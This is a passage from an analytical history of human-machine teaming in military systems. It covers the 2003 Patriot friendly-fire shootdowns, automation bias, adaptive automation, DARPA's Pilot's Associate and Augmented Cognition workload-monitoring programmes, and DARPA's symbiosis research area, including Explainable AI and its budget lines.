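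The board found something wrong at each stage before the launch. Friendly aircraft could identify themselves through several coded radio modes. The battery could send the encrypted query, Mode 4, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The battery could not use the simpler Mode 1, which every coalition aircraft carried, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no data link showing wider air traffic and could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery.

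In the analysis stage, the Patriot computer used very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the Army should have based the criteria on the weapons Iraq was known to have. For the choice to fire, Patriot crews had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised recognising threats in general but not spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

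The operators could therefore check very little. They sent a query, and beyond that they could only try to ask headquarters over the relay or watch the track for longer, which was the opposite of their training. Three minutes passed between classification and the destruction of the aircraft, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense".

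In the second shootdown, in April, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). More people were involved than in the first shootdown, but extra human checks add little if everyone is checking the same kind of display.

Accounts of the operating mode differ. War on the Rocks, a defence website, says the batteries ran in an "automated mode" that let missiles fire without human action. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile themselves. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, calls the operating protocol "largely automatic" and says operators were trained to trust the software. On the ten-level scale, these accounts differ over whether a battery was at level 5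 or at level 6 or above. The difference may have mattered less for the Tornado than the scale suggests, because a crew with a minute to decide, no outside information and instructions to trust the system would probably have approved the launch anyway.

Those instructions made sense for the war the Army had prepared for. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. The batteries engaged all nine that threatened defended areas, hitting eight and probably the ninth. But in the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

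If the software mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in every 10,000 sorties, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of the alarms would be friendly aircraft. In a heavy attack with 900 missiles, the same four false alarms would be fewer than one in 200. An operator should therefore trust the software in the heavy attack but doubt the same software over Iraq.

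The board recommended repairs to Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft, shared data between air defence systems, and more operator control of the batteries. According to War on the Rocks, the Army switched to manual firing after the F/A-18 was lost, and the friendly-fire incidents ended. Two shootdowns in less than two weeks are too few to show that the switch was the reason. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis system. It traces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, to each service's training, processes and policies.

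### What changes when a machine takes over a task

Automation had turned Patriot crews from operators into supervisors. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws lessons from several decades of Army experience with people and machines in combat systems. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published the report, attributes the shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures". Critics of function allocation had long argued that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate, because automating a task changes the work left to people.

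Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied industrial process control, made the classic criticism of how designers divide work between people and machines in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but then rely on people to monitor the automation and do the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Licklider had already complained that SAGE left people with such tasks.

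The operator now has to take over only when something unusual happens, which calls for more skill than routine running does. But the automation has removed the practice that maintains this skill. The operator also can't check the computer's decisions in time, because designers use a computer where it can decide faster than a person or weigh more information. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, since its operators rarely have to intervene.

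De Winter and Dodou point out that Fitts's group had raised many of these problems in 1951, including the risk that a pilot who relies on the autopilot will lose the ability to fly by hand. Bainbridge added an explanation of how the problems follow from automation that works well.

In "MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?" (2002), Sidney Dekker and David Woods rejected what they called the substitution myth, the belief that a machine can take over a task without changing anything else. In their view, Fitts's list rests on the "false idea that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses". They argued that using a computer's strengths to make up for human weaknesses also gives people new strengths and weaknesses, often ones that designers didn't expect.

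A list of who does what would show that Patriot's classification software moved identification from the crew to the computer, but not how it changed the crew's remaining work. Once the computer identifies tracks, the crew gets less practice at reading them. The crew also has a new task, judging whether the computer is right, which requires knowing the computer's criteria. The pace may change too, because a crew that receives a classification in seconds may be inclined to decide within a minute.

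Fitts and colleagues had found the same effect. In most control centres, new flight-tracking boards stood where assistants could no longer see what the controller was doing. Although the boards hadn't taken over anyone's task, assistants stopped learning the controller's job by watching, and the aviation authority faced the cost of setting up special training schools.

Dekker and Woods advised developers to ask how automated systems could become "team players" that coordinate with people, rather than who does what. For Patriot, that might mean a display that shows why the computer has classified a track as a missile and which single piece of new information would change the classification. Such a display would not have supplied the missing codes, but it might have shown the crew how much depended on one unanswered query.

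### Joint cognitive systems and the case against levels

Erik Hollnagel and Woods built an approach on similar objections. They study a person and a machine as a joint cognitive system, one unit that thinks and acts, and ask whether it stays in control when something unexpected happens. What they count as part of the unit depends on the question they are studying.

If the system includes only the Patriot crew and their computer, the Tornado shootdown looks like a classification error followed by misplaced trust. A wider definition of the system adds the planners who had not allowed for the reach of the Patriot batteries when they set the return routes. It also adds the procedure for aircraft without working identification, which the Tornado's crew couldn't use because they didn't know their equipment had failed. Nearly everyone followed instructions, and the system as a whole still lost control.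 But a wide enough definition includes almost everything, and a designer with a limited budget still has to choose what to fix.

Myke Cohen makes a similar argument about AI in Small Wars Journal's *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence at the Strategic Frontier* (2026). For Cohen, trustworthiness belongs to people and AI together, so designers should evaluate how they interact. If an AI reports 90 per cent confidence in its answer, an airport officer deciding whether a bag is safe might find that too low, while a clinician who expects uncertainty in a diagnosis might find it implausibly high. Testing the model alone would show whether the figure was accurate, but not how either person would act on it.

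Joint cognitive systems are the closest of the older ideas to symbiosis, because in both the object of study is the operator and machine together. But any operator and machine form a joint cognitive system, even if they work badly together, whereas symbiosis is a claim that a certain kind of pair does better.

In 2012 the Defense Science Board took up part of this criticism in an official report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, which urged the Pentagon to stop trying to define levels of autonomy. A system can be at several levels at once because it performs many functions. A drone, for example, may hold its altitude with no help while an operator approves every target. The board also thought that levels drew attention to the machine alone, although people are involved somewhere in every autonomous system.

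The board wanted designers to state which cognitive functions they were assigning to the person and which to the computer, how that division would change during a mission and between ranks of command, and what they were giving up as a result. It had dropped the scale but was still asking how to allocate functions, the question Fitts had posed and Dekker and Woods had wanted to abandon. Parasuraman and colleagues had already answered part of the objection, since their model allows a different level of automation at each stage.

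### What the defenders replied

An engineer still has to decide whether to automate something. De Winter and Dodou complain that theories of teamwork between people and machines give no explicit answer, and are so broad that they are hard to disprove. They cite Gavan Lintern's view that nobody who wanted to work with engineers could seriously give up function allocation, and Sheridan's remark that no one had yet worked out what human-machine cooperation means in useful terms.

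One defence of Fitts's list treats it as a scientific theory about what engineers automate. On this view, the list is simple, covers both physical and mental work, and fits the following 60 years, when machines took over data collection and routine control while people kept diagnosis and planning. This is a reasonable defence of the list as history but a weaker one of the list as a design rule, because the fact that engineers usually automate what machines do well does not show that they should.

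An older objection also applies to symbiosis. Nehemiah Jordan argued in 1963 that once designers describe a person in the same terms as a machine, they can always replace the person with a machine. Fitts had accepted much of this a year earlier, granting that anyone who fully understood how a person performs a function could in principle build a device to do it as well or better. Comparing the abilities of people and machines would then lead, step by step, to removing the operator.

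De Winter and Dodou reply that the list credits people with abilities that nobody can describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning, but they concede in the same paper that machine learning had brought this ability to computers. Licklider's argument for symbiosis rests on a similar comparison, so it has the same weakness, though he expected symbiosis to be temporary.

The dispute over levels of automation continued after 2012. The engineer David Kaber questioned whether they were useful in design, and Wickens (2017) answered in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that changes to the model could meet some of the concerns. The model centres on a trade-off between better routine performance and worse recovery from failure, like the one in Endsley and Kaber's experiment. SA Technologies' publication list includes Endsley's reply, *Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy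 design* (2018).

Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with much of Kaber's criticism. In twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, they had found human factors models to be of little use for predicting performance. Their studies resemble operating a Patriot battery more closely than laboratory tasks do. The findings count against using a level of automation to forecast how well people will perform, but not against using one to state who can stop a weapon, which depends on how the designers built it.

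### Automation that hands tasks back

Some of the older models allowed the division of labour to change, so advocates of symbiosis overstate the contrast when they describe it as fixed. William Rouse, an engineer who moved away from fixed allocation, recalled that frustration with MABA-MABA led to the question of why a task should belong to only one performer when either could do it acceptably. He and Yee-Yeen Chu published a study of adaptive allocation between people and computers in 1979. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues examined adaptive automation for the US Navy's tactical aircraft in 1992. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) includes the origins of adaptive automation in its history of the field.

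In adaptive automation, tasks move between person and machine during the work. The trigger may be an event such as an incoming missile, a drop in the operator's performance, or an estimate of workload. Later projects used brain signals. The computer might take over navigation when the pilot's workload rises and return it when the workload falls. Returning the task also gives the pilot some of the practice that Bainbridge thought automation took away. But each handover adds a risk that the pilot will miss it and believe the computer is flying when it isn't.

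De Winter and Dodou describe a 2008 version for cars. A model of the driver's mind estimates workload from age, speed and the curve of the road, and the car holds back its messages when the estimate is high. They doubt that such calculations would work outside the laboratory, where many other things affect a driver.

The car adjusts to the driver from moment to moment, which is already a weak version of mutual adaptation, but it has no memory of this particular driver. It would respond in the same way to two drivers of the same age on the same bend at the same speed, even if they had coped differently before. A stronger form of symbiosis would require the machine to learn from its history with one person. This difference from the older models is narrower than the usual contrast suggests, and the rows of the following table overlap in practice.

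| Model | Unit of analysis | Who adapts | Who holds authority | What researchers measure | How it explains failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function allocation | A single task | The person, through training | Whichever has the task | Speed and accuracy on the task | The designer gave the task to the wrong one |
| Levels and stages of automation | One stage of a task | Mainly the person | Depends on the level | Performance, workload, awareness and recovery from failure | The level was too high for the automation's reliability |
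| Supervisory control | An operator, a computer and the process it controls | Mainly the person, who also reprograms the computer | The person, who sets goals and can intervene | Quality of control, and how soon the operator corrects faults | The supervisor lacked the time, information or skill to step in |
| Adaptive automation | A task at a given moment | The person, and the machine by preset rules | Moves with the task; either side may start the change | Performance and workload before and after a handover | The handover came at the wrong time or went unnoticed |
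| Joint cognitive systems | The person and machine together | The joint system | Depends on the organisation around it | Whether the system keeps control under disturbance | Poor coordination inside the system or with its surroundings |
| Symbiosis | A closely coupled pair | Both | The person, in Licklider's version | The pair against its better member alone | Loose coupling, shared blind spots or harmful adaptation |

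## Machines that monitor the operator's mental state, 1986–2009

A machine that adapts to its operator during a task, as in adaptive automation, needs a way to determine what the operator is doing and how much more they can handle. From 1986, military laboratories developed cockpit software that inferred pilots' intentions from their actions. In the early 2000s, they also attached sensors to operators and estimated mental workload from brain activity, heart rate, pupils and posture.

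### The Pilot's Associate

DARPA and the US Air Force ran the Pilot's Associate programme from 1986 to 1992. *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (Cox, 2009) says the software would analyse the aircraft's systems and surroundings and give the pilot tactical recommendations in real time. An early paper, *The Pilot's Associate*, describes the software as a network of cooperating expert systems, programs that apply the knowledge of human specialists. One subsystem inferred the pilot's intent.

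The US Army extended the work to attack helicopters in an $80 million programme, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* (Miller, 1999) describes its modules. One merged sensor reports into a single picture. Others assessed the battlefield and the helicopter's own condition, and six planning modules made suggestions about routes, survival and attack, among other things. A "Cockpit Information Manager" then selected what to show each of the two crew members.

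To make that choice, the software used a model of every task the crew might perform and the different ways of performing it. Each mission had its own version of the model, prepared before take-off. In flight, the software compared the crew's actions with the plan. Suppose someone on the ground fires a rifle at the helicopter, and its sensors cannot detect the gunfire. The pilot swerves, swings a weapon round and starts talking on the radio. The software matches this pattern to a template for meeting an enemy and infers that the crew is no longer simply flying to its objective. It then replaces the navigation symbols on the map with threats and zooms in.

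Because the software could guess wrong, each pilot had four small illuminated buttons showing the mission phase the software had inferred, each crew member's main task, and the software's own main task. A pilot could press a button to correct the software.

In February and March 1998, four two-person crews flew missions in a Boeing simulator, half the missions with the associate and half with only the advanced sensors and automation that it coordinated. On NASA's workload questionnaire, the crews averaged 46 points with the associate and 57 without. They said it usually detected when they were reacting to an enemy, but occasionally misclassified them as reacting when they meant to fly on. All eight pilots left every display function on, although they could have switched any off.

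The baseline was well chosen, since both conditions had the same equipment and only the coordination differed. But these are pilots' opinions, and Miller published them before anyone had finished analysing how well the crews performed. The trial also tested the inference of intent on a single task, meeting an enemy, and left out the automatic sharing of tasks for lack of time and money.

FlightGlobal reported that Boeing later flew the system in a modified Apache. When the contract ended after six years, the Army and Boeing passed the results to Boeing's unmanned combat aircraft programme, according to Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program*.

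### A loop through the body

DARPA's Augmented Cognition programme, managed by the Navy officer Dylan Schmorrow, tried to detect mental overload from measurements of the body, since an overloaded pilot can make the same movements as a calm one. Its goal was a tenfold increase in the amount of information a person could manage. DARPA had tried brain monitoring more than two decades earlier in its Biocybernetics programme. That work advanced research on brain signals but did not deliver the hoped-for control of fighter aircraft by thought.

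The new programme had a more modest use for brain signals. The machine would use them to estimate the operator's workload and adjust the flow of information to suit. This would in turn change the workload, forming what engineers call a closed loop.

Honeywell developed a system to monitor the mental state of infantry soldiers in situations such as moving through a town under fire while radio messages keep arriving. Sensors recorded the soldier's brain activity, heartbeat, pupil size and skin conductance, which changes with sweating. The laboratory equipment included a 40-channel system for recording brain and eye signals (Ververs, Whitlow and colleagues, 2005, *Building Honeywell’s Adaptive System for the Augmented Cognition Program*).

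Software converts these recordings into "gauges", each a running estimate of some aspect of mental state. One gauge, the engagement index, compares the strength of different brain rhythms:

engagement = beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

The index is beta divided by the sum of alpha and theta. Beta waves are faster than alpha and theta waves, and a higher index suggests that the soldier is concentrating harder. With invented figures, if beta is 6 and alpha and theta are 5 each, the index is 0.6. If beta rises to 9 and alpha falls to 4, the index rises to 1.0, and a system with a threshold of 0.8 would now classify the soldier as busy.

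A set of rules combines the gauges' readings. In one Honeywell experiment, any single gauge could trigger a change, while another experiment required at least two out of three. The software then highlights urgent incoming messages and sends the rest to a tablet computer, where the soldier can read them later. When the gauges show that the soldier's workload has dropped, normal delivery resumes.

Other teams used similar loops to move information from sound to a screen, or to simplify a display. In Avionics' *Q&A Lt. Cmdr. Dylan Schmorrow* (2005), Schmorrow explained that a map would drop detail only when the situation called for it, because the detail was useful. This is the main argument for monitoring the operator, since if less information were always better, the designer could remove the detail permanently and do without the sensors.

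### Twenty gauges and eight volunteers

Before building systems that responded to the gauges' readings, DARPA needed to know whether the gauges measured mental state reliably. In March 2003, 11 research groups brought 20 gauges to San Diego for four days (St. John, Kobus and Morrison, 2003, *DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment (TIE)*). Eight volunteers played Warship Commander, a video game based on naval air defence, in which they had to identify aircraft, warn threatening ones that crossed a line, and shoot down those that ignored the warning.

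The experimenters varied the workload in three ways. Aircraft arrived in 75-second waves of 6, 12, 18 or 24. Either a third or two-thirds of them were ambiguous and needed extra checks. In some sessions, players also had to listen to messages about the ship's condition and answer questions about them. The groups completed 25 of 32 planned sessions. One volunteer stopped because the equipment hurt.

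Eleven of the 20 gauges responded to at least one of the three changes, whereas about three would have done so by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The three arousal gauges, based on heartbeat and skin conductance, detected none of the changes. The game may not have been stressful, since mistakes had no serious consequences for the player.

Gauges also differed in how many people they worked for. In *Overview of the DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment*, St. John, Kobus and colleagues count the volunteers for whom each gauge correlated at least moderately with the number of aircraft. Four brain-activity gauges met this threshold for everyone, as did two gauges that needed no medical sensors, one counting mouse clicks and the other measuring how hard the player pressed the mouse. The pupil gauge met it for 57 per cent.

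The success of the mouse-click gauge is less impressive than it looks, because more aircraft require more clicks. Alan Gevins and Michael Smith, two brain-monitoring researchers, raised the general problem in a commentary printed with the full report. They imagined "workload gauges" made from a light sensor on the screen, a click counter and a microphone, which would also respond to a harder game because it is brighter, busier and louder. They wanted to know how much the brain and body measurements would add beyond what such simple devices could detect. They could not determine this from the experiment, and they judged its scientific results "ambiguous".

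Gevins and Smith were also wary of the newer sensors. Sensors that shine near-infrared light through the forehead can estimate how much oxygen the brain is using, but muscle and skull affect the reading. They cited reports of higher brain oxygen readings in some dead people than in some healthy living ones.

### Four prototypes

In the second phase, four companies built complete loops, each for a different kind of military work. *DARPA Improving Warfighter Information Intake Under Stress* (Morrison, Kobus and Brown, 2006), whose title uses the programme's new name, reports the results. The Navy example was the job of coordinating Tomahawk missile strikes, which was so difficult that new officers spent a full deployment alongside their predecessors. DARPA hoped that one officer could eventually do the work of three.

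| User and developer | Participants | What the machine did | Main gains over the same task with the help switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infantry soldier (Honeywell) | 13 students and university staff | Rescheduled messages; gave directions through a vibrating belt | Message comprehension 100%; ambushes avoided 380% |
| Vehicle driver (DaimlerChrysler) | 5 test drivers on German roads | Delayed extra tasks, or switched them between sound and screen | Performance on spoken commands 108%; on visual commands 72% |
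| Missile strike coordinator (Lockheed Martin) | 12 or 15 company staff (the report gives both) | Changed the order and timing of alerts | Score for redirecting missiles 642% |
| Operator of 12 drones (Boeing) | 3 company and Air Force engineers | Faded map detail, added sounds, marked the most urgent task | Bombs on target 241% |

Percentages like these depend heavily on the starting score. A soldier who goes from avoiding one ambush in ten to avoiding five improves by 400 per cent, while one who goes from five to nine improves by only 80 per cent, though both avoid four more ambushes. The meaning of the percentages is also unclear. Morrison and colleagues treat a 100 per cent improvement as a doubling, so 380 per cent should mean nearly five times as many ambushes avoided, but they describe it as nearly four times. Boeing's figures also come from a subset of the data it collected while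 still refining its system.

A bigger problem is that every team compared its system with the same task done without help, so the gains combine the effect of the help with the effect of providing it when the sensors indicated overload. Honeywell's belt vibrated on the side towards which the soldier should walk. It came on when the gauges showed that attention was running short, and stayed on until the soldier had finished navigating. Such directions would probably help most people avoid ambushes, regardless of their mental state.

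Honeywell answered that soldiers who used the belt all the time would learn less about their surroundings. This is plausible, and an experiment could test it by giving one group a belt that is always on, another a belt that the gauges control, and a third a belt that follows a simple rule, such as coming on whenever three messages are waiting. Everyone would then draw a map of the town. The sensors would be justified if the second group avoided as many ambushes as the first and drew better maps than the other two. The helicopter trial had come closer to this kind of comparison, since it kept the automation and removed only the coordination.

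Morrison and colleagues call the second phase "an unqualified success", but they acknowledge that in several cases it was unclear whether performance had improved because the help came at the right moment or simply because the automation or the display was better.

The teams' accuracy figures have a similar weakness, because they measure agreement with a script that may not have matched the operator's actual workload. Lockheed Martin's software classified workload as high or low, and about 90 per cent of the time its classification matched the busy and quiet periods that designers had written into the simulation. Honeywell likewise checked its gauges against demanding events in its script.

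### Out of the laboratory

Events in the field are not scripted, and much more interferes with the signals. Muscles produce electrical activity that can drown out brain signals when a soldier runs or drives over rough ground. Military equipment adds electrical noise. Even in San Diego, the researchers had noticed interference they could not trace.

Brain rhythms also vary between people. For about one person in five, the rhythms of interest fell outside the frequency range that the software expected, and software trained on one person did worse on another. Anecdotal evidence suggested that the rhythms also drifted within a person after 40 minutes to three hours. Each team needed about an hour to set up the sensors for a session and 10 to 45 minutes to calibrate them for each run, which was too long for a soldier to stop on patrol.

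Better sensors might solve most of these problems, but they would not reveal what the person is thinking. Suppose a soldier's gauges are at their highest because he or she is trying to work out where shots are coming from. A message marked routine arrives from another squad, which has seen movement on a roof. The soldier needs this message more than any other, but the scheduler sends it to the tablet because it uses only the gauge readings and the message's priority.

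All four teams concluded that they also needed "context gauges" to track what was happening around the user. Boeing already had a simple one, and its system offered help only when the brain and body readings and the backlog of tasks both indicated overload. The Pilot's Associate had instead followed what the crew was doing and estimated workload from the list of tasks, so it would have missed a pilot who was struggling with an easy task.

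The Army continued its efforts to monitor operators' mental states. *Iterative Experimental Design to Mature Cognitive State Classification Techniques from the Laboratory* (Dorneich, Whitlow et al., 2007) describes work on moving the classification of mental states from the laboratory to the field. *Augmented Cognition Transition* (Dorneich, Whitlow et al., 2009) reports further work that Honeywell did for the Army's Natick soldier research centre from February 2007 to May 2008.

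By then, the focus had moved from equipment for operations to collecting data during training, where leaders could compare the sensor readings with a video of the exercise, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. Henry Girolamo, who managed the work at Natick, made deployment conditional on experts deciding that the information was good enough to make commanders change how they communicated with their team leaders.

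### Adaptation in one direction

These programmes took close coupling further than the other claims that make up symbiosis. Honeywell's software responded within a second of a demanding event, faster than a soldier could have asked for help. But the coupling was narrow. Licklider wanted a person and a computer to exchange ideas, whereas Augmented Cognition read signals that the person did not choose to send and could not easily correct.

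The machine also adapted to the person. Calibration fitted the software to one person's brain rhythms, whereas the car in the 2008 study would respond the same way to two similar drivers. But the teams hardly tried reusing a calibration, even for the same person, so the software had little chance to build on earlier sessions. It also learned only to recognize the person's signals, not how the person thinks or what they tend to overlook.

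Researchers paid much less attention to how operators would adapt to the machine than to how it would adapt to them. Soldiers who don't know that the system holds back routine messages may take silence to mean that nothing has happened, and so not check the tablet after a firefight. Morrison and colleagues warned that help could disrupt the work if operators did not understand why it started and stopped. This risk was real because most systems used different triggers to start and stop the help. When a neural network combined the signals, even the developers could not tell which aspect of mental activity had triggered the help.

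Yet the main results are task scores and ratings of how easy the work felt. An experimenter could easily have measured the operator's understanding of the machine by pausing the task and asking what it would do with the next message. The helicopter programme did better on understanding, since its buttons showed the crew what the software had inferred. Its pilots rated the system as almost always predictable, but there is no report that they were asked to predict its behaviour.

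Neither programme measured synergy, because both compared people who had more help with people who had less and never measured how well the machine performed alone.

Research on monitoring operators has continued, and some of the same gaps remain to be filled. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, proposes classifying mental workload from bodily signals and behaviour together, and using the result to adapt the machine. The next steps Rauffet lists include a transparent dialogue between person and machine and the study of how they work together over time.

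The language-model planning tools of 2025 and 2026 change what such monitoring could add. A major who discusses a strike plan with one already tells it what he or she is thinking about, which no workload gauge could detect. The exchange may not show that the major has been awake for 30 hours and has stopped checking the answers. A sensor might detect that, but its developers would still have to show that it did better than a rule based on the time since the major last slept.

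## DARPA's symbiosis research area and its critics, 2014–2025

For at least four years, "symbiosis" was the official name of a DARPA research area. In October 2016, DARPA's website listed Cyber, Analytics and Symbiosis as the three areas of work funded by its Information Innovation Office, the successor to the office Licklider had run at ARPA. The goal for Symbiosis was "Partner with Machines". The Pentagon was promoting human-machine teaming in the same years through its Third Offset strategy, but "symbiosis" was DARPA's own word.

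### From colleagues to partners

In most years, DARPA's Information Innovation Office (I2O) invited proposals on anything its existing programmes did not cover. *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-wide* (2016) justified symbiosis by arguing that it was no longer enough for engineers to give machines well-defined, high-volume or high-speed tasks and leave the complexity to people, much as Fitts's list recommends. *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-wide* (2018) made a similar request in different words.

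| | 2016 call | 2018 call |
|---|---|---|
| What machines would become | "Colleagues" | "Partners in problem solving" |
| What a mere tool does | Executes pre-programmed instructions | Executes rules that people wrote, or generalises from data that people prepared |
| The problem | The world moves faster than people can understand and act | Sensors and networks produce more data than people can take in |
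| Military uses | Cyberspace operations, intelligence analysis, command and control | Battlefield decisions, shared understanding of contradictory information, unmanned systems |

By 2018, the office counted most machine learning as a mere tool. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) describes a scheme consistent with this view, which the office's former director, John Launchbury, set out in 2017. Launchbury divided AI into three waves. Systems in the first wave follow rules written by experts, and those in the second learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. A third wave, which had not yet arrived, would reason through unfamiliar problems. Under this scheme, DARPA does not yet have a machine that counts as a partner. Software that could transcribe a radio conversation would have looked like a colleague to an engineer on SAGE, but by 2018 it was considered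 a tool. Neither call sets a test for when a machine has become a partner.

The military uses changed too. In 2016 they were all desk work. Scripted cyberattacks came too fast for human defenders, and long hours and stress wore out command and control staff. The 2018 call adds unmanned systems to work with soldiers and carry out missions "with higher degrees of autonomy". The office was now asking under one heading for machines that work more closely with people and machines that depend less on them. These goals don't always go together, but they can, as when a drone that avoids trees by itself leaves its operator free to think about the mission.

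In 2016 the office claimed that machines could bring "super-human objectivity" to intelligence analysis, a claim it did not repeat in 2018. Software can apply the same rule to every report, while an analyst who decides early on that a convoy is carrying missiles may read every later report as confirmation. But applying a rule consistently does not make the result objective, because the rule itself can be wrong, like the one that led the Patriot computer to classify a Tornado jet as a missile in 2003.

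The 2016 call also lists what the machines should be able to do: understand speech, extract information from different media, learn, reason from experience, and respond intelligently to unforeseen events. The list covers only changes to the machine and omits what Engelbart would have considered the other half of the system: how officers should train, how a staff should reorganise its work around the machine, and how anyone would learn when to overrule it.

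DARPA did fund work on the human side of symbiosis elsewhere. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, through its Agile Teams programme the agency sought mathematical descriptions of how human teams and machines could work together, and wanted experts in organisational theory and cognitive science as well as mathematicians. The 2016 list therefore shows only what researchers were likely to propose if they took the symbiosis heading literally, not that the agency had no interest in people.

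### Three programmes out of 41

Symbiosis was one of the office's three research areas, but it had far fewer programmes than the other two. *DARPA I2O Demystified* (Keromytis, 2017), a briefing by one of the office's programme managers, listed 22 programmes under Cyber, 16 under Analytics and three under Symbiosis.

One of the three, Probabilistic Programming for Advancing Machine Learning, developed languages in which a programmer writes down assumptions about how data came about and the software works out what follows. It gave software developers better tools. Communicating with Computers was much closer to what Licklider had wanted. Its researchers studied how a person and a computer could make something together, such as a structure of toy blocks, by talking and pointing. The third programme, Explainable AI, became the best known.

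### Explainable AI

A neural network can label a truck in drone footage as a missile launcher without giving any reason that an analyst could check. DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, tried to make such systems explain their outputs. DARPA complained in its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) that most machine learning systems offered no explanation, or one that was too detailed, too abstract, not abstract enough or meaningless to the user. It budgeted $62.3 million for the programme over fiscal years 2018 to 2020.

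The research teams worked on learning methods whose results people could interpret, and on interfaces that turned those results into explanations. For pictures, a common explanation is a heat map, which shades the parts of the image that most influenced the answer. If the shading falls on the truck's launch tube, the analyst has some reason to accept the label, but if it falls on the road, the network may only have learned that the launchers in its training pictures were usually parked on roads.

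DARPA also funded work on a theory of what makes an explanation good. In 2019 David Gunning, who managed the programme at DARPA, and David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory, which evaluated it, set out several measures, including whether users liked an explanation, understood the system better, did the task better and trusted the system to the right degree. An explanation can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. For example, an analyst may like a heat map and feel better informed but still accept the same wrong labels.

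Gunning, Eric Vorm, Jennifer Wang and Matt Turek reviewed the program's results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program: A Retrospective* (2021). Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. But explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and an explanation that took a lot of effort to interpret could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. No single kind of explanation suited every user. One team found that users' trust rose more when they could also give the system advice than when they only received explanations.

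The most valuable of these results for the major choosing among strike plans is that explanations help when the AI is wrong, since that is when the major should reject its suggestion. But the benefit depends on time and attention, which a commander lacks. For example, a Patriot crew with one minute to decide cannot use an explanation that takes two minutes to read.

Users also did most of the adapting, and the system provided explanations to help them adjust to it. The programme came closest to mutual adaptation in its finding about advice, which concerned trust, and trust is good only if the system is trustworthy.

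### What Congress paid for

Congress met symbiosis as a line in the defence budget. The line was called "Language Technology" when DARPA reported spending $74.3 million on it in fiscal 2014. "Language Understanding and Symbiotic Automation" had joined the list of projects by May 2017, in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2017). By March 2019 the line was "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis". The change of name did not bring money at once, since spending in fiscal 2018 was $69.2 million, slightly less than four years before. Then DARPA asked for $161.2 million for fiscal 2020, to be divided as follows:

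| Programme | Request ($ million) | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 26.1 | Give reasons for a machine's conclusions |
| Assured Autonomy | 25.6 | Guarantee the safety of autonomous systems that learn |
| Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives | 25.0 | Produce several readings of conflicting reports |
| Automated Knowledge Acquisition | 24.1 | Merge new sources of data without human help |
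| Accelerating AI | 24.1 | Speed up approval and vetting by involving people less |
| Human-Machine Symbiosis | 16.9 | Enable machines to work with people as colleagues |
| Knowledge-directed AI Reasoning Over Schemas | 15.5 | Find patterns in sequences of events |
| Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents | 4.0 | Translate languages that few linguists know |

The programme named Human-Machine Symbiosis would get about 10 per cent of the money, while two programmes that aimed to take people out of a task would get 30 per cent.

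Automated Knowledge Acquisition would spare engineers from matching the labels in one database with those in another whenever a new source arrived. Licklider, who spent hours converting the results of six experiments to a common scale, would have welcomed this. Accelerating AI is harder to reconcile with his idea of symbiosis. DARPA complained of "excessive human involvement" in some Pentagon processes, and one of the tasks it hoped to hand over to machines was judging people's trustworthiness and intentions, which Licklider had left to the human partner.

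Two of the programmes fit the name "symbiosis" better. One of them, Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives, was a more modest response to the bias that the office had promised to cure with "super-human objectivity". DARPA explained that analysts at the time often studied each medium separately and settled on one interpretation of events, dropping the others for lack of evidence even when nothing contradicted them. The software would keep several interpretations available and let users change them. It can be useful without being more objective than the analyst, because it keeps in view possibilities that the analyst has stopped considering.

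The small Human-Machine Symbiosis programme planned software agents that would learn to support individual operators in planning tasks. The machine would adapt to the person, which is half of mutual adaptation. This goes beyond the brain-signal calibration of the Augmented Cognition years because the agent would learn how a person plans. The programme also planned to select human-machine teams that do better than teams chosen on each member's individual performance. This is a sensible aim, since the best officer and the best software may not make the best pair. However, it only compares teams with each other, so the better team could still do worse than its own software working alone.

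The project was loosely defined. Keromytis had filed the translation programme under Analytics in 2017, yet it was the largest item in the symbiosis project's accounts for fiscal 2018. A member of Congress would have learned little from the project's title about whether a particular programme involved a partnership between people and machines.

### The heading goes and the budget line stays

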